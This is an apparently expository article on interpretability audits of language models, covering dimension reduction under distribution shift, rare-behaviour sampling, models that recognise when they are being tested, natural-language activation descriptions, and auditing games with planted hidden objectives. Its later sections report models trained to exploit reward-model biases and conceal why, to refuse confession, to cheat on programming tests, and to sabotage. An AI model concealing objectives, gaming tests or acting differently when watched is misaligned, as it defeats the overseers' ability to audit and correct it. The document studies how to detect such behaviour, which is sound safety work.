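In a transformer's attention mechanism, each position produces two vectors, a query and a key, and takes the most information from the earlier positions whose keys best match its query. In this model, the first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the matching bracket. The second layer's keys and queries each had 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues collected these vectors from 1,000 training sequences, found their leading directions with a method closely related to PCA, and projected every key and query onto the first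 four.

The reduced model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On sequences with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the reduced model often made different predictions. An auditor who had tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions were enough and underestimated what the original model could do.

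The errors suggest that the discarded dimensions helped distinguish one odd depth from another and one even depth from another. The number of brackets between a bracket and its partner is always even, so the leading directions strongly represented whether a depth was odd or even. The reduced models kept that distinction but blurred finer ones, and tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one.

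Length alone does not explain the gap. The sequences with familiar patterns had at most 30 brackets and most others were longer, but the gap also appeared on new patterns of similar length. Fifteen pairs of brackets can open and close in about 9.7 million ways if nesting has no limit, so almost any fresh sequence drawn like the training data has a new pattern. The test set with familiar patterns, which the reduced model passed, was therefore the unusual one. On fresh sequences, the results were nearly identical to those on long sequences with new patterns.

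Some simplifications make a model look better than it is. On sequences nested more than ten deep, the original model was correct about 75% of the time. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend only to the best-matching position, the simplified model agreed with the original on new patterns but was slightly more accurate on the deeply nested sequences. An auditor who trusted the simplified version would have expected the original to succeed on some sequences where it fails.

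### The same test on computer code

The team then trained larger models, with four layers of four attention heads each, to predict the next character in Java functions. They reduced the keys and queries of one head at a time and looked only at characters the original model predicted correctly. The reduced models agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training.

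The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function. For repeated words, reducing one head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. This head seemed to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which the model can often predict from the characters just before them.

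New inputs don't always cause a gap. Java functions with deeper nesting than in training didn't, possibly because the surrounding code also helps to predict the brackets. In another experiment, models learned to turn commands such as "turn thrice" into actions, and a reduced model handled new combinations with the verb "jump" about as faithfully as familiar ones. Earlier work had found that models which succeed at this task represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions found from the other verbs would also fit "jump".

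Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes for the gaps they found. The data used to choose the directions may lack the new cases, and adding some should then help. Or the data may include the relevant feature, but the model may represent it too weakly for it to appear among the leading directions, as Lampinen and colleagues found for hard properties. Adding more data would then help much less.

Neuroscience has had the same problem. Some cells in the retina respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Researchers who showed the retina only simple bars and grids could not have discovered what those cells do, however carefully they analysed the recordings.

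### When the active directions rotate

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far the active directions turn when the inputs change, whereas the bracket experiment compared predictions. They studied sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary of directions to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input.

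Let *M* be the average of *hh*ᵀ over a set of inputs, where *h* is the activation vector. This is the covariance matrix without centring, so a change in the mean also counts as a shift. The *r* leading eigenvectors of *M* span the active subspace. A projector is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside a subspace and removes the rest. If *P*_new is the projector for the active subspace on new inputs and *P*_dict the one for the dictionary's *r* leading directions, the faithfulness gap is

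Δ = ‖*P*_new − *P*_dict‖,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero if the two subspaces coincide and √(2*r*) if they are at right angles.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first says that the active subspace can turn only so far for a given change in *M*. If the dictionary's leading directions match the active subspace on the original inputs, then

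Δ ≤ (2/γ_old) × ‖*M*_new − *M*_old‖,

where γ_old is the difference between the *r*th and (*r* + 1)th eigenvalues of *M*_old. When these are nearly equal, a tiny change in the inputs can swap the directions that belong to them.

The second bound concerns the cost of the gap. The extra loss is the average squared length that the dictionary's *r* directions miss, minus what the best *r* directions for the new inputs would miss. It satisfies

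(γ_new/2) Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_N)/2) Δ²,

where λ₁ and λ_N are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of *M*_new, and γ_new is its counterpart of γ_old.

For example, a layer might have two units and eigenvalues of 4 and 1 on the new inputs, and a dictionary might have one leading direction, 30 degrees from the best one. The gap between the two directions is √2 × sin 30°, or 0.71. The loss is 1 for the best direction and 1.75 for the dictionary's, so the extra loss is 0.75. Both sides of the second bound equal 0.75.

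The bounds are much weaker when the spectrum falls slowly. In the invented 4,096-unit layer, the 64th and 65th eigenvalues differ by only 0.00024. Changing *M* by about 0.1% of its size is enough to push the first bound above the largest possible gap, where the bound rules nothing out. At that gap, the second bound limits the extra loss to between 0.015 and 64, but the layer's total variance is only 8.9.

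### Measured gaps in language models

Lim and colleagues trained their dictionaries on ordinary text, then measured the gap on web text collected after the models' training, on financial filings, and on HaluEval, a set of prompts meant to make models state falsehoods. When *r* is 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31.

| Model and tool | Original kind of text | Later web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
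|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2 small, sparse autoencoder | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia-1.4B, sparse autoencoder | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The quantity 1 − Δ²/(2*r*) converts a gap into an overlap between 0 and 100%. For GPT-2's transcoder, the overlap falls from 73% on the original kind of text to 22% on HaluEval. The model's activations rotated, since the active subspaces for the original text and the filings overlapped by only about 25%, compared with 75% for the original text and later web text.

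The autoencoders fit this account less well. Even on the original text, GPT-2's autoencoder had an overlap of only 26%. On the filings, its gap was slightly larger than the gap of about 10.83 expected between two random sets of 64 directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space. However, its dictionary has 24,576 entries, so it can also use directions outside its leading 64, and a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that it reproduces the activations badly.

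The gap also did not reliably predict how well the explanations worked. The team tested them by removing the 32 most influential features and measuring how much the predicted token's score fell, as a share of the fall from removing every feature. With GPT-2's transcoder, this share was about 1.0 on the original text, the later web text and the filings, but 0.74 on HaluEval, even though HaluEval and the filings had almost the same gap. The share is hard to interpret because it can exceed 1, which would mean that removing 32 features lowers the score more than removing all of them.

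### A remedy that needs the new inputs

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer first rotates the dictionary's leading directions onto the new active subspace, then refits the dictionary to the new activations while limiting how far it moves. The features' activations on each input stay the same. The calculation takes three seconds or less for the two smaller models.

On HaluEval, the adjustment raised the score for GPT-2's transcoder from 0.74 to 0.96. Rotation alone closed the gap but lowered the score to 0.44, and refitting alone gave 0.85. For an autoencoder in Llama 3.1 8B, the full adjustment raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794. The score for GPT-2's transcoder also rose on new text of the original kind, from 1.01 to 1.11. Lim and colleagues attribute this increase to small differences between any sample and the whole corpus. Some of the improvement may also come from choosing the method's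 settings partly by this score.

The method requires samples from the new distribution, and an auditor who has them can include them in the audit anyway. In the main experiments, the team used 2,000 prompts to estimate the new subspace and, where they refitted the dictionary, 2,048 activation vectors. Changing the dictionary also means rechecking earlier explanations. In a test with three groups of words, such as nationalities, features kept the direction of their effect on those words in 93 to 96% of cases.

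### One input in 100,000

Even a sample from the right distribution can miss a rare behaviour, as with unit D in the first section. More generally, suppose a behaviour occurs on a fraction *q* of inputs and moves the activations by a distance *d* along one direction. Let *B* be 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Its mean is *q* and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). If the behaviour is unrelated to other variation along that direction, it therefore adds a variance of

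*q*(1 − *q*)*d*².

With *q* = 0.00001 and *d* = 20, this variance is 0.004. An ordinary direction with a variance of 1 has 250 times as much variance, even though the behaviour, when it occurs, moves the activations by 20 of that direction's standard deviations.

If a behaviour occurs on a fraction *q* of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random inputs is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*q*. For a behaviour that occurs on one input in 100,000, that is about 300,000 inputs. With 5,000 inputs, the chance is only about 5%, yet if the model then handles ten million requests a day, the behaviour will occur about 100 times a day. Seeing it at least ten times, perhaps enough to start studying it, would take about 1.6 million inputs for the same 95% chance.

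Once the behaviour is in the sample, looking for extreme inputs works better than counting dimensions. If a layer has 4,096 independent, normally distributed units with a variance of 1, the squared distance from the mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The behaviour adds an average of 400 to the squared distance, so an input that shows it would rank among the most extreme. Real activations have more outliers, so the auditor would have to look through many harmless outliers too.

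Sampling by kind of request can greatly reduce the number of inputs needed. Suppose the behaviour occurs only in requests about one medicine, which make up 0.1% of traffic, and on 1% of those requests. An auditor who tests about 300 of them has a 95% chance of seeing it. This works only if the auditor thinks of that kind of request. It also doesn't help much in finding a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because the phrase may never appear in ordinary traffic, though an attacker can type it at any time.

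### When a model can recognise a test

Audit inputs may also differ from ordinary prompts because they look like tests. Suppose a model represents this difference along one direction, with a value of 3 for every test prompt and −3 for every ordinary one. In an audit of only test prompts, the direction has no variance, and centring the data removes its constant value. In an equal mixture of test and ordinary prompts, its variance is 9. The test-only audit would also miss any computation the model performs only when the value is negative.

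*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported that models represent the difference between tests and deployment, and warned that test results may not predict behaviour in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe on at least one layer of every model it examined could tell 200 test prompts from 200 real conversations better than chance. But benchmark questions look different from chat messages, so a probe may detect the format instead of the purpose.

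Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's purpose from its format in experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. She trained a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, then rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. Rewriting the messages in formal, academic language without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe's labels.

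She then trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and correctly labelled every test item in a conversational format. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because those items were all opening lines of dialogues from one data set. An opening line may contain no sign of a test, so the probe may have learned to detect the data set instead. Testing the probe on conversational items from a new source would help settle this.

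A model can also represent the difference without that representation affecting its answer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the strongest signal around the middle of most of its 35 models, but adding the direction at a single layer hardly changed the behaviour of the three models it tested this way. A stronger intervention across several layers might have an effect.

Tests before release matter more if problems become harder to catch afterwards. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's own pre-release tests, several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. An auditor should therefore include real conversations where privacy allows, and compare test prompts with ordinary requests in the same format. An explanation that holds only for prompts that look like tests does not explain the model's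 computation in ordinary use.

### Holding out whole kinds of input

Because a random split puts the same kinds of prompt in both halves, a better test of an explanation leaves out all the prompts of one kind:

1. Before any analysis, group the prompts by properties that might matter, such as topic, language, format, length, source, and whether they look like tests.
2. Set one kind aside. Use the others to choose the directions and write the explanation, including what it predicts for the missing kind.
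3. Run the full and reduced models on the missing kind, and record how often they agree and whether the predictions hold.
4. Do the same with fresh prompts of the familiar kinds, to see how much disagreement to expect without a change of kind.
5. Repeat with each kind left out in turn, and report every result.

With 200 prompts in each test, the reduced model might agree with the full one on 98% of new prompts of familiar kinds and 81% of prompts of a kind the audit left out. The 17-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reporting only an average could hide such a failure. If agreement is 97% for nine kinds of prompt and 60% for the tenth, the average across the ten kinds is still 93%.

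Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show how often explanations fail to transfer even within one task. They looked for circuits, small sets of components and connections that reproduce a model's behaviour. For each of 136 pairs of task variants, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. They counted a transfer as failed only when the shortfall exceeded the random variation they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven.

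In one task, the model read which object was in which box and then had to name the object in a given box. A circuit found with questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A score of 1 matches the full model. An auditor who treated "objects in boxes" as a single kind of input would have missed the difference.

An auditor who mixes all the kinds of input from the start can miss that an explanation of one kind fails on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. It mostly combined parts of the other two circuits, so its high scores did not mean that the model used one mechanism for both tasks.

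The auditor can hold out combinations of concepts as well as whole kinds of input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained linear probes and sparse autoencoders on some pairs of concepts, then tested them on a pair that had never appeared together, although each concept had appeared with others. Both methods failed on the new pair. For a chatbot, the auditor could include medical questions in English and legal questions in French in the audit, but hold out medical questions in French.

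When an explanation fails on a held-out kind of input, the auditor can add those prompts and choose the directions again. If a few more directions restore agreement, the original prompts probably did not reveal them. If agreement stays low, the model may represent the relevant feature too weakly for a variance-based method to find. In either case, the auditor has now used this kind of input and must test the revised explanation on another, so it helps to reserve at least one kind until the end.

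Success on ten kinds of input would still be weak evidence that the explanation works on kinds nobody tested. Even if the auditor had drawn the ten at random from all possible kinds, the explanation could still fail on up to 26% of kinds, at 95% confidence. In practice, auditors choose kinds they can think of and collect, so even that limit doesn't apply.

The auditor can, however, look for unfamiliar inputs after the model is released. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to measure how far an individual input departs from familiar ones, and finds that even minor shifts detected this way can lower a model's performance. An unusual input may be harmless, but the auditor can still save it and test the explanation on it.

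## Working out how much of a model an audit can cover

An auditor who has a corrected dimension count and an explanation that holds on new kinds of input still has to say what share of the model's computation they have examined. They can't calculate this by dividing the number of directions inspected by the number of dimensions, because a layer can represent many more features than it has dimensions.

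### More features than dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Exactly one feature is active on each input, and all three are equally common. The activations then have the same variance in every direction, so PCA could return any two perpendicular directions. An auditor who studied both would cover all the variance but might not examine any of the three feature directions.

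A larger layer has room for far more directions if they don't have to be exactly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 0 for a right angle and 1 for identical directions. A standard argument gives a lower bound on the number of directions that fit in 4,096 dimensions if every pair has a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1.

Give each direction 4,096 coordinates, and toss a coin to make each one either 1/64 or −1/64, so that every direction has length one. The cosine between two such directions is the average of 4,096 random signs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from zero. The probability that it reaches 0.1 or −0.1 is at most

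2e^(−4,096 × 0.1² / 2) = 2e^(−20.48),

or about 2.6 in a billion. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs among *N* directions, so the probability that at least one pair overlaps too much is at most

*N*(*N* − 1) × e^(−20.48).

This is less than 1 for *N* up to about e^(10.24), or 28,000. If the probability of failure is less than 1, some set of coin tosses must succeed, so at least 28,000 such directions exist.

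The true maximum is much higher. Suppose we pick directions one at a time and reject any that overlap too much with those already picked. Each picked direction rules out at most 2.6 in a billion of the candidates, so we can pick at least about 390 million directions before the candidates run out.

Packing features this tightly causes interference. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If 100 features are active with a strength of 1, reading one of them picks up an error of about √100/64, or 0.16, from the others. If all 28,000 were active, the error would be about 2.6, far larger than the signal. So the model can use this many directions only if few features are active at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found on the order of a hundred active features per token in the dictionaries they trained. The calculation shows how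 many features could fit in a layer, but nobody knows how many a given model has.

### An inspection budget

A hypothetical model with 32 layers of 4,096 dimensions has 131,072 dimensions to inspect. If each took ten minutes, inspecting them all would take about 21,800 hours, or 12 years of full-time work for one person.

Inspecting features instead of dimensions takes much longer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. At ten minutes per feature, inspecting them all would take five million hours. Features can also matter in combination. 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and inspecting those at ten minutes per pair would take another 83,250 hours.

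These totals are rough. Neighbouring layers share much of their residual stream, so many directions repeat, and most pairs of features probably never interact. A language model can also label each feature from texts that activate it. If each label took ten seconds, 1,000 copies of the model running in parallel would label all 30 million features in about three and a half days.

Automated labelling makes the number of features less of an obstacle, but the labels can be wrong. With an error rate of 1%, 300,000 of 30 million labels would be wrong, and the auditor would not know which ones. Labelling also can't reveal a feature that the dictionary left out.

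### What a dictionary leaves out

Training also penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once, so a feature that rarely matters to the reconstruction may never get an entry. In the invented layer, for example, leaving out the behaviour from the previous section that occurred on one input in 100,000 would increase the reconstruction error by less than 0.05% of the total variance.

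Activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can still affect the model's answers. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced all the feed-forward blocks of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder for it, which had 10 million features. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. They had left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

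Small errors can add up to a result like this. If each of the transcoder's 17 layers independently changed the answer on 4% of prompts, about half of the answers would stay the same.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use "error nodes" to add back the activity that their replacement model misses. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. An auditor should report how closely the outputs match without the error nodes, because the match is always perfect when they are included.

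A feature missing from the dictionary can also be mistaken for something missing from the model. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often represents a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with it. They found features for these planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the dictionary may have lacked a feature for the word.

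### A quarter of prompts

Both teams used these dictionaries to draw attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they remove the less influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

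Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is subjective, and they chose the prompts, so it doesn't mean the method explains a quarter of the model's computation. They write that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", given its first letter, N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affected where the model directed its attention, which the graph leaves out.

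Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models, so outside auditors could draw the graphs themselves. More recent tools describe activations in words, which makes it much easier to look for something unexpected.

### Describing activations in words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two modified copies of a model together. The first writes a description of an activation vector, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to know in advance what the vector represents.

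The reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance, which is different from the share of the model's features that the descriptions mention. In the invented layer, the top 284 components hold 70% of the variance, so a tool could explain that much without conveying anything about the other 3,812 components.

The descriptions also contain false statements, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check than claims about the text. When one description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had ignored a calculator's wrong answer because it had already worked out the right one, the team used an attribution graph to confirm this explanation.

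Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to sample tokens instead, and can miss things. To find out whether Opus 4.6 represented that it was being tested, the researchers described 50 random tokens from each response. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, this method detected awareness of the test less often than the model stated it openly. The statements took up a small part of responses that were thousands of tokens long. If a statement fills 1% of a response, 50 random tokens have a 61% chance of missing it. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the statements did not mention a test, so sampling was not the only problem.

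An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation instead of writing a general description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a version of the model fine-tuned on questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' scores by 10%. A question can also suggest a plausible answer that isn't in the activation.

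### Other layers and longer training

The original natural language autoencoders read one layer at a time. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much this misses in Qwen3-8B, using versions of the model trained to keep a secret word. Their standard autoencoder, trained on layer 24, revealed six of the secret words more reliably when they gave it activations from an earlier layer.

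A later version that reads 28 layers at once was better at finding these words. However, its training still rewards only the reconstruction of layer 24, so it may leave out information from other layers that doesn't help with that reconstruction.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging activations over several tokens, so that one description could cover a longer passage. This suits information present throughout the passage, because averaging over 64 tokens leaves such a signal unchanged and reduces unrelated variation to about an eighth. A signal at only one token shrinks to a sixty-fourth, making it eight times weaker relative to the unrelated variation. In their tests, wider averages made it harder to find the secret word, which appeared mostly in descriptions of the start of the answer. Wider averages also made it easier to detect that the model had invented a fact, until the average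 extended beyond the invented passage.

More training did not always help either. Every test score improved in the first 100 training steps, but the scores for recognising a text's historical period and for identifying the method behind a mathematical answer later declined while the reconstructions kept improving. An auditor who chose the autoencoder with the best reconstruction score could therefore get a worse tool for the audit.

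### Audits with a planted objective

The most direct way to measure what an audit would miss is to hide something in a model and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned about 52 such biases from invented research documents. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in the earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to the training data.

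An auditor who looked in the right place could easily see the objective inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for reward-model bias were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when no bias was relevant. In one conversation, the model abruptly brought up calling the emergency services in 42% of its answers and voting in 56%. Inhibiting these features reduced the rates to 6% and 0%. The chocolate habit also had strong pathways that did not depend on the features, so finding the shared objective was not enough to fully explain every behaviour.

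Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an automated auditor. *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is the company's summary of the work. It reports that an auditor without access to the training data found the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

If the attempts were independent, 20 of them would have a 92 to 96% chance of finding the objective at least once. But an auditor who didn't know the answer would also have to recognise the few correct reports among the wrong ones.

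The successful tool read a single layer just before the middle of the model. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Sparse autoencoders, which the team had trained on generic text, did not reliably help, even at the earlier layer. They had features for habits such as adding chocolate, but none for reward-model bias in general. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that in the earlier *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training text included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them.

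Automated auditors did better when they could search only the data from the model's first stage of training than when they could search the data from every stage. The invented documents were in the first-stage data, but auditors with access to everything mostly searched the later stages, where they seemed to expect to find the cause.

### Fifty-six models and five more

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The auditor succeeded if any guess was right.

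The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many different text openings for the target to continue. This tool needed no access to the target's internals.

The internal tools examined very little of the model. The sparse autoencoder tool used 50 prompts and one of the model's 80 layers, and showed the auditor at most 50 features per token. Even so, for one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts with this tool, compared with 1 of 16 with conversation alone. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two of the tools that needed no internal access.

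The benefit of internal tools depended on how the team had trained the models. When the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by more than three percentage points on average. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the auditor sometimes followed misleading results or failed to use good ones. In models that cheated on programming tests, for example, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for competitive programming, but the auditor asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable one might do better.

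Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on five models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag the two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. With only three saboteurs tested, the true detection rate could also be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

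### What system cards report

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing and risks, with each major model. These cards now regularly include work on the model's internals. *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on how internal representations changed during training and on suppressing the model's representation of being tested. The Claude Opus 4.6 card describes experiments that use activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools.

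Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. Descriptions of their activations showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched. This led researchers to find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used these descriptions while training Claude Opus 4.8, and found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

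For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored internal activations on a large scale across reinforcement learning transcripts. The online summary *White-Box Interpretability* says the sparse autoencoder read one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In the smaller Haiku model, a layer at about that depth was the wrong place to look for the planted objective. This may not hold for Mythos Preview, but an auditor would want the same features checked at other depths.

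Internal inspection is also only one part of a risk assessment. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### A few directions or nearly all of them

An auditor who can name the risk has good reason to inspect only a few directions, because reading thousands of unrelated features would add little. A single direction can strongly affect refusal, and one group of features controlled much of the planted model's behaviour. The auditor can test such directions by changing them, repeat the test on new inputs, and practise on models with a planted version of the same problem.

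However, how much an auditor learns from finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find the problem. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the search would find it a quarter of the time. If the search finds nothing, the auditor's estimate should fall only to 7.7%. With a detection rate of 90%, it would fall to 1.1%. Lindsey and colleagues write of their own methods that failing to find a problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards thinking a model safe.

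The auditor would need to inspect almost everything to rule out problems that nobody has named. Suppose one feature in a dictionary of 30 million features controls a dangerous behaviour, and the auditor reads features at random. The chance of finding it equals the share of features read, so a 95% chance requires reading 28.5 million. Reading 300 and finding nothing suspicious shows only, at 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of the features, or 300,000, are suspicious.

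An auditor who read the whole dictionary could still miss what causes the behaviour, which might depend on a feature that the dictionary lacks, a combination of harmless-looking features, or an input that the auditor never ran. Lim and colleagues found that the active directions turn when the inputs change, so any figure for coverage applies only to the inputs used to measure it.

Targeted inspection is sufficient for a named risk if the auditor has measured how often it detects similar planted examples. Current tools cannot show that a large model contains nothing dangerous, and inspecting more principal components would not change that. An auditor who needs stronger assurance can restrict the model's inputs and actions and monitor it in use, which reduces the need for a complete inspection.

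### When to stop

Before they start, auditors should choose a stopping rule that suits the question they are asking. Otherwise, they may stop at the first explanation that looks convincing.

| Audit question | When to stop | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model represent a named property? | A probe works on held-out kinds of input, or fails at every layer although the same method finds a comparable property known to be there | The property is present, or this kind of probe cannot find it |
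| Which directions produce a named behaviour? | Keeping the directions preserves the behaviour on held-out kinds of input, removing them ends it, and adding more makes no clear difference | These directions account for the behaviour on the inputs tested |
| Does the model have a named hidden objective? | The auditor has completed a search whose detection rate on planted examples is high enough | The objective is present, or the search missed it with a stated probability |
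| Does the model contain anything dangerous? | The agreed budget runs out | What the auditor found, and a list of what they did not examine |

Suppose the reduced model agrees with the full one on 97.5% of 200 held-out prompts with 300 directions, and on 98% with 400. That is a gain of one prompt, so the last 100 directions made no clear difference. The auditor should still check rare but serious cases separately.

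For the third question, the number of planted examples limits what the auditor can claim. To show with 95% confidence that a search finds at least 90% of such objectives, the auditor would have to find 29 out of 29 independent examples. Several versions of one behaviour are not fully independent, so the 56 models in *AuditBench* provide less evidence than 56 unrelated behaviours would. The examples should also include models trained to conceal the objective, since the search may work much worse on those.

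The fourth question has no natural stopping point. The auditor can divide the budget between features that look relevant and a random sample of the rest. The auditor can use the random sample, but not the hand-picked features, to estimate how many suspicious features remain.

### What the audit report should state

A reader of an audit report needs six pieces of information to judge a dimension count. The entries below are invented and describe a layer with 4,096 units.

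| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 483 distinct prompts of nine kinds, in English and French, each with two wordings; last token only; layer 20 of 32 |
| Measure | Participation ratio of centred, unscaled activations, with the full covariance spectrum attached |
| Corrected count | 200, with a 95% interval from 185 to 216; 141 before correction |
| Behaviour preserved | With 300 directions kept, the model gives the same answer on 98% of new prompts of the nine kinds |
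| Held-out result | The same answer on 81% of prompts of a tenth kind, medical questions in French |
| Unexplained remainder | 5% of the variance in this layer; the cause of the 19% of changed answers; 120 of the 300 directions, which have no tested explanation; the other 31 layers; any behaviour with a trigger outside these prompts |

The participation ratio was 200, but it doesn't measure how many directions are needed to preserve the model's answers, so the auditor kept 300. The 98% agreement measures how well the reduced model works. It doesn't measure how much of that model anyone understands, and the auditor has a tested explanation for only 180 of the 300 directions.

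With these entries, the auditor could write: "We can reproduce most of this model's answers to nine kinds of question from 300 directions in layer 20, and we can explain 180 of those directions. The result does not extend to French medical questions, and we have not tested for hidden triggers." A company planning to use the model for French medical advice would know it needed another audit first.
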